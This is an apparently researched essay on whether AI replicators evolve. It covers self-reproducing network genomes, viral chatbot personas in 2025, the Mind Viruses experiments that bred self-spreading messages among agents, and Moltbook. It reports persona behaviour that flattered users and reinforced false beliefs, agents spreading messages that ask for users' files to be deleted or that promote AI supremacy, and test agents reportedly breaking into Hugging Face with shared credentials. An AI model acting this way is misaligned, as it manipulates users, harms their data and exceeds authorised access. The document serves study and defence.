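The mathematician John von Neumann proposed this double use of a description, as instructions to follow and as text to copy, in his work on self-reproducing machines. Mutations come from sampling. The network assigns a probability to every possible next character, and the box draws one according to those probabilities, so it sometimes draws an unlikely character. A network that has memorized its genome well produces few mutations. The box never inspects a genome or chooses what an offspring will be.

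Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which is 1,791 characters long and builds a network with about 1.2 million weights. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring genomes were exact copies. Every error in the rest was fatal. In one case, the network saved its offspring as "ox.tering.model", a name the box did not look for. To check that harmless errors are inherited, Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores. In one descendant, "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same change.

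Other models could write such genomes too. Given only a description of the box and the kind of network required, five of nine leading models produced a genome whose offspring could reproduce. Two open models with about 30 billion weights also succeeded, but none of the smaller ones that Hintze ran locally did.

### Two mutations in sixteen generations

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze deliberately built an ancestor that copied itself poorly. Its network had about 27,000 weights and learned so slowly that only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome also had 48 extra lines, called "genes", that together set the network's width, its number of layers, how fast and how long it trained, and when training stopped. A mutation in one of these lines changed a setting slightly instead of breaking the program.

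Each generation had 100 networks, and each network got 40 units of compute. The ancestor used 15.6 units for training and 1 for each offspring, so it could produce 24. The next 100 genomes were then drawn at random from all the offspring. A network could therefore get more working offspring into the draw by training with less compute, which left more for reproduction, or by copying itself more accurately.

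Copying got worse at first, and in generations 1 to 3 only 7 to 12 of the 100 networks worked. By generation 16, the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5 to 92 percent. Two mutations account for the change. Each disabled two genes by deleting the line break between them. One mutation made the network slightly wider and let it train a little longer, and the first network with it made 12 exact copies out of 21. The other raised the learning rate and made training stop at a lower error, and the first network with both mutations made 21 exact copies out of 25. All 88 working networks in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

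The ancestor had made 2 exact copies out of 24, so the double mutant made about ten times as many. With an advantage that large, a variant grows from 1 percent of a population to half in about two generations, compared with 48 generations for a 10 percent advantage. The experiment needed at most about 1,700 training runs because single mutations could make such a large difference. But Hintze had put the adjustable settings into the genome and left them badly tuned. Selection tuned those settings, while gradient descent did the learning in every generation.

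An earlier version of the experiment selected parents in proportion to how little they trained, regardless of how many of their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained took 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### Adaptation and drift

Hintze next tested what happens to parts of a genome that do not help with copying. These experiments tracked single lineages, because following whole populations for hundreds of generations would have taken too much computation. At each step, a few offspring competed and one replaced the parent.

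One genome carried an abridged short story as comments, and selection favored copying accurately with little computation. Over the run, the computation needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The network lost its attention layer, which lets a language model relate one piece of text to another, because it could store the genome as a list of characters and their positions. The story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters and its wording deteriorated. When selection rewards only copying, it removes abilities that copying doesn't need, including some that make a language model useful.

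A second lineage carried 100 facts written as questions and answers, and its ancestor could answer all 100 questions. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated, including a question that now began "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" The network still answered 84 of the questions correctly, but nothing in the selection preserved the facts.

The third lineage was selected for its score in a simple game, in which a player has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The player has a blind spot and cannot tell the blocks apart at a glance. The genome included a table of 64 letters that determined how the player moved and what it remembered in each situation. A random table gets about 47 percent of trials right, and the best possible table without memory gets 77.5 percent. At each step, the box took 20 offspring and continued with the best-scoring one that could still reproduce. The lineage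 had a perfect table by step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

This lineage could adapt because its training program contained a "self-mutator", which trained the network on copies of the genome with about one in 16 letters of the table randomized. The network therefore learned to vary the table while copying everything else accurately. The lineage adapted about as fast as a plain program that mutated the table at random, so the language model added nothing to the search, unlike the models that propose considered changes to prompts. The selection was also directed, because Hintze chose the game and used its score to select.

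Even the replicator deteriorated in ways that did not affect the score. At step 2, a mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, but this no longer affected selection. At step 97, the self-mutator mutated and could no longer produce three of the table's 12 letters. The finished table plays one game very well, but it is a list of ready-made responses and does no searching.

### Why copying errors can fall to zero

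Training a new network for every offspring takes a lot of compute, so Hintze also tried having networks pass on their weights. In this version, the network writes a program that copies the network's own weights, changes a few at random, and saves the result as the offspring. The same text contains the table for the block game, and networks that score higher in the game have more offspring.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. None came close to a perfect table. Working networks improved from 50 percent of trials correct to an average of 57 to 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate, where a typical copy had about one changed weight, most populations died out. The same weights produce both the copying program and the table, and most of the text is the copying program, so a random change that affects the text is more likely to break copying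 than to improve play. Biologists call the buildup of such damage a mutational meltdown.

Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, nearly every working network had come to write "#0" in the middle of the line that changes the weights. Python ignores the rest of a line after a #, so the offspring got an exact copy of the parent's weights. This change arose independently in all twelve populations.

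Such a change spreads because perfect copying produces more working copies. If 10 percent of a mutating network's copies fail to work, a variant that copies perfectly leaves 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as many working copies. It then grows from 1 percent of the population to half in about 44 generations, unless a helpful mutation gives a competitor a larger advantage first. Helpful mutations are much rarer than harmful ones, so perfect copying tends to win, after which no new variants arise for selection to act on.

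Selection lowers mutation rates in animals and plants too, but the rates cannot reach zero, partly because very accurate copying takes extra time and energy. Computers copy files exactly with almost no extra time or energy. Hintze tried to prevent freezing by not letting any network identical to its parent reproduce, and all 80 populations under this rule died out.

An AI agent that copies its own weight file, as some have done in tests, reproduces without evolving because the copies don't vary. The same is true of a prompt that users paste word for word.

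Hintze's failures do not rule out using weights as a genome. The paper covers only small networks and a narrow range of designs, and it leaves open whether a better design is possible. A mutator that left the copying program alone, like the one in the earlier block-game lineage, might avoid the meltdown, but the design would still have to keep selection from switching the mutator off.

### Teaching a larger model's offspring

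A genome short enough to write out cannot contain everything a useful language model has learned. Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model with 0.6 billion weights, learned from about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It does not store that text and could not write it out for a child model. Hintze instead used it to train a child that had the same design but started with random weights. The parent generated a large body of text, and the child learned to match the parent's probabilities for every next token. The child also occasionally trained on a genome containing the code for the whole procedure.

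The child learned to write the genome well before it gained most of its parent's other abilities. After about 1 billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked, and many were exact. After 2 billion tokens, its margin over chance on seven benchmarks was still only about a third of its parent's. For example, if the parent scored 70 percent on a four-choice test, where chance is 25 percent, the child would score about 40 percent.

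Hintze extended the trend to 100 billion tokens. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41 percent of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits the results about as well, so more training might preserve more of the margin than the curve predicts. Some loss is still likely, because models trained on other models' output tend to lose rare content. Hintze measured only one generation. If the next generation also kept a third of its parent's margin, it would have about a ninth of the original margin.

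Training one child on 2 billion tokens takes about two days on a rented H200, a data-center processor, and costs $100 to $200. On a consumer graphics card it takes three days. Training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training a population of 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. Hintze concludes that evolving a population of accurate copies is infeasible for now.

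That holds for an amateur, but less clearly for a company. At the same rental prices, 16 generations of 100 children, as many as in the small-network experiment, would cost roughly $0.8 million to $1.6 million. But this would produce only imperfect copies of a very weak model, and costs rise steeply with model size. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, so models small enough to teach this way cannot yet write the code for their own reproduction.

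### Copying weights and inheriting training data

Hintze writes about evolution by these routes that "Large, capable models are not on this path". Teaching a child model takes too many resources and loses too much knowledge, while copying weights rewards perfect copies. Hintze is more worried about tiny models, which can already evolve into narrow specialists with few resources. In principle, someone could replace the block game with a security weakness to exploit, but that would again be directed selection because someone would have to choose the target.

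One route that Hintze did not test might avoid both obstacles. A large model could copy its weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy on a slightly changed version of the texts it had inherited. The exact copy would keep the parent's abilities, the changed texts would supply heritable variation, and each offspring would need only one fine-tuning run instead of full training. Other researchers have built parts of this, including models that write their own fine-tuning data and programs that merge and mutate the weights of a population of models. As far as Hintze knows, nobody has yet combined inheriting, mutating and selecting the training texts.

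Such a system might produce useful variation, since Gan and Isola found that small changes to a large pretrained model's weights often improve it at a particular task. But perfect copying would have an advantage here too, because a model that skipped the fine-tuning would reproduce faster and with less risk of damage. Variation would persist only if changed texts helped often enough to outweigh the slower reproduction and added risk.

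## Chatbot personas that spread through their users

Copying a persona takes only some text and a user willing to paste it, because a company already runs the model. Personas seemed to spread this way on a large scale in 2025. Most of the evidence comes from *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which Adele Lopez published that September.

### The wave of 2025

Lopez calls the characters "spiral personas" after their favorite symbol, the spiral, which their writings connect with consciousness, unity among AIs and recursive growth. Their posts are full of alchemical signs and strings of emojis, and often call the user a "Flamebearer". Lopez avoided AI tools in her search, in case they hid or distorted something.

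Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. The great majority began with GPT-4o, which then handled most ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, so its release alone doesn't explain the increase in April. Lopez mainly suspects an update on March 27. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and a notoriously flattering version of GPT-4o both arrived later in April, after the increase had started.

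In a typical case, a user reports in April that the AI has "awakened", sometimes after pasting a seed prompt. In May the user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long statement that the chatbot wrote, and mostly stops posting about earlier interests. By June the user and the persona have a joint project, such as writing seeds, publishing the persona's spore, starting a forum, campaigning for AI rights, or posting manifestos meant for future training data. By July the chatbot writes nearly everything the account posts, and some personas hold long exchanges with one another while their users copy the messages back and forth. Lopez says that the timing varied a good deal and that she put the phases in this order partly for narrative clarity. Most of these users were not psychotic, though she thinks most of the personas did harm by reinforcing false beliefs.

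### Who is missing from the sample

Lopez could find only people who posted. A persona that asked its user to keep quiet, or never mentioned posting, would have left nothing on Reddit. The finding that these personas get users to spread them is therefore partly a result of where she looked. Also, only one person decided which accounts counted as cases.

Lopez also had no denominator for her cases. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, credits her with a count of about 10,000 cases in 2025. For another purpose, Lopez roughly estimated that users started 15.8 billion GPT-4o chats between April 1 and August 7. Together, these figures give about one persona for every 1.6 million chats. A tendency that rare would escape almost any test before release, yet it could have produced all 10,000 cases without any copying.

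*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, up to November 2025. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot began to rise when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Posts about AI sentience, and posts of long poetic text by the chatbot, began to rise around the end of July 2024. That date is approximate because the method let a trend change only at major product releases. Seeds can't have caused this later rise, which began eight months before the burst Lopez describes. But the study did not count spiral personas separately, so it can't confirm the burst.

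*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports that people had sent to a support group. In most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, it began between April and September 2025, which fits Lopez's dates and comes from a different source. About two thirds of all the reports involved ChatGPT. The content overlaps only partly with Lopez's account. Among 102 people whose reports described delusions, 47 believed the AI was conscious, but only 17 had mystical beliefs of the technological kind. The questionnaire for relatives and friends did not ask whether the affected person had found a prompt online, so the study provides little evidence about how anything spread.

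### Variation, inheritance and copying

Seeds varied widely in wording, in the character they described and in how much pseudocode surrounded it. Lopez found one pair spreading seeds with explicit instructions to overwrite the reader's basic picture of reality.

Inheritance is harder to establish, because the same text can have different effects. Lopez gave several models a message made of emojis and symbols, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. Most translations shared a vague theme, that mind and heart should not be bound, but differed in nearly everything else. Claude Sonnet 4 said the message had no meaning, and Kimi K2 read it as advice on protecting human imagination while using machines. Lopez judged the fidelity poor.

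Two personas may also resemble each other without either having inherited anything. Some users were upset to see "their" insights in other people's posts and assumed someone had stolen them. Lopez takes this as a sign that the main themes usually arose independently. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes conversations that began with science fiction, cosmology or ideas for inventions and still arrived at AI sentience. The screenwriter Micky Small was using ChatGPT for ordinary writing in spring 2025 when it told her it had been with her "through lifetimes", according to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). In *Spiralware*, Pollak recalls named personas that sometimes emerged mid-conversation. This looks more like Sperber's attraction than like selection, with the same character re-forming from a few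 cues in each conversation.

Newer models can in principle inherit a persona through training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) evoked Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that became famous in 2023, in newer models just by writing "You are Sydney" in their instructions. The paper calls the result "Memetic Sydney" and cautions that it may not closely match the original, because so much had since been written about Sydney. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on the spiral manifestos.

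Nobody counted how many people reused each seed, so it is unknown whether some were copied more than others. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Verge, says that many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement. A few seeds might still have spread widely while the rest did not spread, which would be strong selection, or hardly anyone may have reused any of them.

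There is no evidence that later seeds worked better than earlier ones. Someone could test this by collecting dated seeds, running each one many times on a single fixed model, and comparing how often the persona appears with and without the seed. Reuse counts would show whether the more effective seeds also spread further. Lopez has been archiving spores, so some of the material exists. Even a clear improvement might come from writers testing their own seeds, which is the directed part of the process.

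In any case, selection would have had so little time that only very large advantages could have mattered. If a seed took a week to produce its next copy, there were about 18 generations between April 1 and August 7. A variant with a 10 percent advantage that started at 1 percent of the population would have reached only about 5 percent by the end. From the same start, a variant that left twice as many copies as its rivals would have passed 50 percent in seven generations.

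### The persona and the pattern

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay from February 2026, asks what would follow if spiral personas were parasites. It argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, which can exist in text, in a model's behavior and in a person's beliefs, and that the persona is more like a symptom. It compares the pattern to a virus, which cannot move or act by itself, and suggests that a prion may be a closer match. Prions are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way, and they can arise spontaneously as well as spread.

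A persona's aims can differ from the traits that selection favors. Two personas might both sincerely want friendship and a peaceful life alongside humans. One is content to chat, while the other also describes lonely AIs waiting for someone to wake them, which leads its user to post a seed. The second is just as sincere but leaves more copies. After enough rounds, most personas would be of the second kind, and questioning them about their motives would reveal nothing sinister. In the Price equation, sincerity may have no covariance with the number of copies, in which case selection would not change how common it is.

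The essay also raises a concern about AI welfare. If people help personas that seem to be in distress, selection could favor personas that appear to suffer, or that really do. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* had said that spreading these texts is an ordinary act of kindness for someone who believes they come from trapped minds. Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed how important the chatbot made them feel. Some texts include explicit requests to copy them. AInauten News (2026) describes a post that ended with a call for readers to spread its message through books, scientific papers, videos and music.

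Lopez regards the persona as the agent. This is compatible with the essay's view, since an agent and a replicator need not be the same thing. The pattern isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the model or the user does any planning. According to the essay, however, a persona that could try different approaches and keep what works could adapt faster than selection alone would allow. Its aims would then matter, because it could try to spread.

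### Predictions for late 2026

*Persona Parasitology* predicts that different ways of spreading will favor different amounts of harm. A persona that depends on one long relationship does badly if its user is hospitalized. One that spreads through posts needs the user only to stay well enough to post, and one that spreads through training data needs only an uploaded manifesto. Where AIs pass the persona directly to one another, nothing selects against harm to people. The essay also predicts that personas will specialize, because one suited to a particular route will tend to be worse at the others.

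Its most testable prediction is that distinct strains should appear within about a year, with some suited to Reddit and others to Discord, and some keeping up long relationships while others end quickly. If the personas still had the same style, behavior and audience in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. If individual personas combined several routes of spread, that would count against the whole comparison with parasites.

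So far the descriptions look uniform. In August 2026 Loupia described a single belief, centered on AI consciousness and rights, across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. Brinsa described much the same doctrine in September. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that communities interested in AI sentience have been converging on recursion, awakening, hidden patterns, mirrors and portals, although it supports this partly with a paper from 2024. The pairs Lopez followed had also used seeds, archives, forums and manifestos together.

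This counts against strong selection, but not decisively. Reporters who look for "spiralism" will find personas that talk about spirals, and they could miss a strain that had dropped the theme, since it might not have a name yet. The essay also said that differentiation would take longer if the phenomenon stayed small, as it seems to have done.

The other three predictions are in worse shape or remain untested:

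- Useful behaviors, such as forming pairs and seeking continuity, should last while decorative features drift. The spirals and mirrors are still there. The essay had allowed that they might be useful in some way, which makes the prediction hard to refute.
- If AI companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Lopez saw two personas converse in base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but this was in 2025 and there is no sign that it was a response to suppression.
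- Harm should split toward the extremes, with more quiet, harmless cases and continued severe ones. The reports that Morrin and colleagues studied can't test this, because people sent them in to describe harm.

### One model's training as the cause

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* offered an explanation that doesn't require personas to replicate. Vaguely spiritual prose is common in the text that models learn from, and some users find it gripping. A model rewarded for engagement or upvotes would learn to produce such prose, and perhaps to steer receptive users toward it. User approval did influence how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Millions of people were talking to the same model, so similar personas could have appeared in many places without spreading from one user to another.

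The sudden start supports this. Even if the number of cases had doubled every week, growing from 10 to 10,000 by copying would have taken ten weeks. Lopez instead saw awakenings begin almost at once among GPT-4o users, a few days after an update.

The personas can't all have come from one model, however. Lopez suspects that GPT-4o was unusual only in starting spiral personas unprompted, since other large models will play them on request. One of her cases seems to have involved only DeepSeek, a Chinese model. She also sees the tendency in two Claude models known for drifting into "spiritual bliss", and *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports similar talk of resonance and consciousness in laboratory experiments. So the ability was probably widespread, and GPT-4o's training made it far more likely to appear. Copying clearly let personas spread to models that would not have started one themselves, but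 selection at most made an existing disposition more common.

### The decline after August

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and Lopez noticed the phenomenon subsiding that month. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts from the week after the retirement that complained about GPT-5, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30 percent of them involved emotional attachment.

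Later evidence points the same way but is informal. Someone who had tracked individual cases during 2025 rechecked them in December and found only about half still active. The moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk estimated from memory that such submissions had fallen to between a half and a third of their earlier level. Neither observer had a comparison group, and many Reddit accounts go inactive within months whatever their topic. The dates in Morrin and colleagues also become sparser after September 2025, but their survey closed in early February 2026, and people often take months to report harm. According to Loupia's headline, spiralism is gaining followers, but a total for one year can't show a trend.

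The timing of the decline only roughly matches GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI brought the model back for paying users within days and did not permanently remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026, so much of the decline came while the most devoted users could still use it. Many of them suspected that the restored version was weaker. News coverage, new safeguards and fading novelty may all have contributed to the decline.

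The decline is still informative about copying. Suppose each case leads, through seeds and posts, to an average of R further cases. If R is below 1, each persona that arises spontaneously accounts for

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

cases in total. With R at 0.5, that makes two, so half the wave would consist of copies, yet it would fade once spontaneous cases stopped. With R above 1, it would have kept growing without GPT-4o until it ran out of receptive users. The cooling therefore suggests that R was below 1 after the switch to GPT-5. Seeds still often worked on the new model, so the shortage was probably of people willing to paste and repost them. If R was 0.5, an average seed's line had at most a 3 percent chance of lasting five generations, and a better variant would have needed to leave more than twice as many copies as the average just to keep its line going.

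## Ideas that pass from agent to agent

People had to paste the personas of 2025 from one chat into the next. AI agents, language models that work for long stretches with tools such as files and messages, can pass text to one another directly. In August 2026 Vassilis Papadopoulos, McNair Shah, Sam Zimmerman and Jack Lindsey published *Mind Viruses*, which describes experiments on ideas that spread by leading each agent that adopts them to pass them on.

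### A coding team and a chain of strangers

In the first setting, six agents shared a computer and a list of coding tasks. One of them started with instructions to hold and spread a belief, and it could only message the others. Some beliefs were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and some were harmful, such as the view that AI should dominate people. Each of the other agents kept notes for its future self. After 30 turns, a separate language model scored these notes from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant the notes clearly argued for the belief, counted as an infection.

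The first agent did most of the persuading itself, so this setting provides little evidence of how far a belief can spread from agent to agent. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to pass the belief on, few of the other agents adopted it.

The second setting, a chain, tests that. Two agents meet, take ten turns each, and then lose all memory of the conversation. Each keeps only the files on its own computer, including a persona file, whose text becomes part of its instructions whenever it wakes. Agents that picked up the message then meet new agents, and the cycle repeats. Each round of meetings is called a hop. The team also used the chain to test requests for action, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. An agent usually counted as infected only if its files contained the message and would probably make it spread the message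 after waking. For beliefs, the team also questioned the agents and scored their answers.

### How the team bred the messages

The researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, write variants of the messages, and they scored each variant by how well it spread. For beliefs, the score also depended on whether the belief survived. The search typically ran for nine generations for the coding team, with four trials of each candidate, and for up to 14 generations for the chain. Each generation had nine new candidates, and the best three became parents, so a full 14-generation search tried about 130 candidates.

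Keeping three of nine candidates provides about 1.6 bits of selection, so 14 generations provide about 22 bits, far too few to determine messages of several hundred words. As with prompts evolved for tasks, most of the wording came from the mutator, which also read transcripts of the meetings.

Selection also did not create the messages' odd style, which resembles that of the spiral personas. Of the successful messages, 99 percent dealt with consciousness or persistence, but so did 96 percent of those that Kimi wrote before any selection. Talk of resonance fell from 29 percent to 22 percent after selection. Rewriting the messages to remove such themes made the harmful beliefs spread less well on average, but had a mixed effect on the action messages, so the style may help a message spread.

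### Which agents caught what

In the coding team, a belief in AI welfare spread on five of six models. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2, which failed to write the notes that would have counted as spread. A belief in AI supremacy spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the chain, all four action messages spread on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The first agent, whose persona file contained only the message, infected 61 percent of the agents it met. Among later carriers, 88 percent had stored the message in their persona file, and they infected 55 percent of the agents they met. The rest had stored it in another file and infected only 17 percent, mostly because they never mentioned it after waking.

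Together, the later carriers infected about half of the agents they met. If that rate holds, the message multiplies when each carrier meets more than two new agents.

Other models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the message even when it was the first agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always resisted. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not reliably safer. Agents with an empty persona file were easier to infect, while agents with coding work to do often failed to pass messages on.

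A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to the persona file, stopped the action messages almost completely. Some of the warned agents persuaded the carrier to delete the message. The team then ran the search against warned Haiku 4.5 agents for 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, and no message got past the first hop. The best one infected a first agent about 5 percent of the time. The warning probably works because every successful message the search found contained an explicit request to pass it on. A message that spread without such a request might get around the warning, but this kind of search was unlikely to find one.

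### How the message wears away

A message can keep spreading after it has lost its original content. The researchers put the six beliefs bred for the coding team into the chain. Two failed with the first agent, and one stopped spreading within a few hops. The other three were still spreading after ten hops, but the agents' answers to questions showed little of the original belief, and less with each hop.

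Some beliefs bred to pass along the chain also eroded. One began as a claim that agents depend on American technology and, by a late hop, had become a remark about the processor and operating system the agent was running on. Another lost its position on AI rights and kept only a promise to treat the next mind as real. Some agents blended the message with the helpful persona they already had, and each retold it in its own words. This is the attraction that Sperber described. *Thought Virus* found that a bias planted in one agent, through text with no apparent connection to the bias, also weakened across a network of six agents but persisted.

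Selection in the chain got around this by favoring messages that told each agent to copy at least part of the text word for word. After a small drop at the second hop, the action messages' infection rates stayed roughly constant because most copies were exact. Verbatim copying easily exceeds the fidelity threshold, but it also leaves little variation for selection to act on.

### Twenty hops without a mutator

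In another experiment, Kimi proposed no changes and nobody ranked the messages. The team sent the four action messages through chains of 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop, and variation came only from the agents copying them. A judge decided whether each new agent had caught the message, and only the agents that caught it went on to the next hop. If about half the meetings succeed, this filter applies about 1 bit of selection per hop.

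Two of the messages stayed almost unchanged. A third lost much of its text, and the fourth split into two groups of versions, one fairly close to the original and one with little in common with it. The team then tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each. Some versions of the third and fourth messages infected more agents than the originals.

This comes close to undirected selection, because a message that stopped spreading would have disappeared without anyone judging it. The evidence is thin, however. An infection rate measured over 50 meetings has a typical error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of several versions will look better than it is. The team also cleared all other files between hops, so messages could spread only through the persona file. The only improvement was in how well the message got copied.

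One surviving version had gained a passage inviting later agents to change the text, which the team suggests may have helped it adapt. In Hintze's experiments with networks that copied their own weights, by contrast, the survivors had switched off mutation.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Most of its agents use OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model every few hours to act for the agent's owner. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site listed 2.6 million registered agents by February 12. It cites a study in which the top 10 percent of posts received almost 97 percent of the upvotes. Upvotes don't copy a post, so selection could act on posts only if agents also reused what they read.

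First, it is unclear how much of the activity was the agents' own. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to separate agents that ran on a schedule from those whose owners probably intervened. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 percent posted at regular intervals, 55 percent posted very irregularly, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, such as claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found that none clearly began with an agent running on its own.

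Irregular timing is weak evidence about any one account, since technical trouble can also cause it. The method got some support when the site went down for 44 hours and every owner had to log their agent in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 88 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 37 percent overall. This shows that these accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites separate evidence that activity peaked during North American and European business hours.

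### Whether the agents learned from one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested for adaptation using about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days. They turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects got similar numbers.

The researchers first tested whether agents responded to votes. For each agent, they took ten consecutive posts, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the next ten posts were closer to the successful ones. On average they were not, and the result looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

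In the second test, Li and colleagues examined whether commenting on a post influenced what an agent wrote later. They measured how similar the agent's 20 posts before the comment and its 20 posts afterward were to the post it had commented on. The later posts were no more similar than the earlier ones, and comparisons with randomly chosen posts gave much the same result.

The site as a whole did not converge either. The average subject of a day's posts soon settled, but individual posts remained as varied as before, and new phrases kept replacing old ones. The most influential accounts changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend notable users or posts. Only 15 got comments, and only one got recommendations of real accounts or posts.

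These measurements would miss some kinds of learning, because an agent that picked up a useful command or a catchphrase might still write about the same subjects. Twelve days is also a short time. Brach and colleagues cite one study with a contrary result, in which agents shifted their content toward patterns that earned upvotes.

One likely reason for the inertia is that an agent's persona file affects its behavior more than anything it reads. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. Changing only the persona file changed the average length of a post or comment from 9 words to 261, while changing only the model changed it from 92 to 216. The agents could not edit their own persona files, so nothing they read could change the text that most affected their behavior. OpenClaw can allow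 such edits, and in the chain experiments the persona file carried a message best.

### Looking for a lineage

Li cites an estimate that about a third of all messages on Moltbook duplicated a few templates. But much of this repetition came from scripts, and at one stage four accounts had written 32 percent of all comments. If one owner's script posts a template a thousand times, the copies reflect the owner's persistence and don't show whether readers pass the template on.

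*Mind Viruses* searched for real transmission in 1.4 million posts from before March 18. It removed spam for one cryptocurrency token, about half of the total, then used keywords and a language model to find posts meant to spread themselves. That left about 2,000 posts by about 400 accounts. In nearly every group of similar posts, a handful of accounts had written most of them. A few other agents did repost, but they stopped when the main accounts did, so the message had traveled one hop at most.

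The crustacean religion was a partial exception, because other accounts kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But it was also famous among people, so owners may have passed it from one agent to another.

Without a second hop, improvements could not accumulate along a lineage, and none of these studies found a post whose later versions worked better than earlier ones. The search looked for explicit requests, so it could have missed messages that spread without them.

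Replies also drifted quickly from the subject of the opening post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li measured how fast the post's features faded in the replies below it. The half-life was 0.58 levels of reply in threads that people had probably started and 0.72 in the agents' own threads, so each level kept about 30 percent of the previous level's features in the first group and 38 percent in the second. If reposts lost content as fast, a variant would need to leave about three times as many copies as its average competitor to hold its share.

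### A wiki where agents did copy

Agents elsewhere have imitated one another closely. Between May 24 and June 22, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small German wikis. Each agent existed for about an hour and had to answer a series of timed questions. Agents on later questions wrote down what they had learned, and agents on earlier questions read it. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. The full record of edits is public, including what each agent could have seen before it wrote.

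De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames that had worked on the test pages. They found that agents chose options roughly in proportion to how often those options appeared in front of them. If a page had received 20 of the last 100 edits, a newcomer picked it about a fifth of the time. The number of agents that had already used a page made little difference once its visibility was held fixed.

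The agents copied names and wording in the same way. An agent that saw only one of two invented labels on a page used the other 5 percent of the time. For a capitalization habit, the figure was 14 percent. Fidelity for a single feature was therefore 95 percent for the labels, which is above the 91 percent that a variant with a 10 percent advantage needs, and 86 percent for capitalization, which is below it.

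The wiki had variation, heredity and very unequal success, but a variant didn't have to be better than the others to become fashionable. De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers who built usernames from pieces, copying each piece from the last thirty names 93 percent of the time and inventing one otherwise. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, and the most popular one appeared 477 times. The real figures were 256 and 432. In what biologists call neutral drift, a variant with no advantage can still take over by luck, so popularity among agents is poor evidence of fitness. If no new variants arise, a variant's chance of taking over this way equals its current share.

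Usernames and capitalization are also where one would least expect selection to matter. The study did not measure whether the answers and workarounds on the wiki improved, or whether they helped later agents pass the test more often. The agents had a reason to keep useful notes because they all faced the same test. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) gives a similar account of another reported incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with the help of a message board where they shared discoveries, credentials and attack methods. Old messages carried goals and information from one test run to later ones. Knowledge can accumulate this way without selection among variants, because each agent adds to the notes on purpose.

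### What the score supplied

*Mind Viruses* used a score to pick the better messages out of nine and start the next attempt from those. On Moltbook, a slightly more contagious post needed luck to survive, and authors got no report on why readers ignored a post. The score also kept the content stable by penalizing beliefs that changed as they spread, whereas an open network rewards only spreading.

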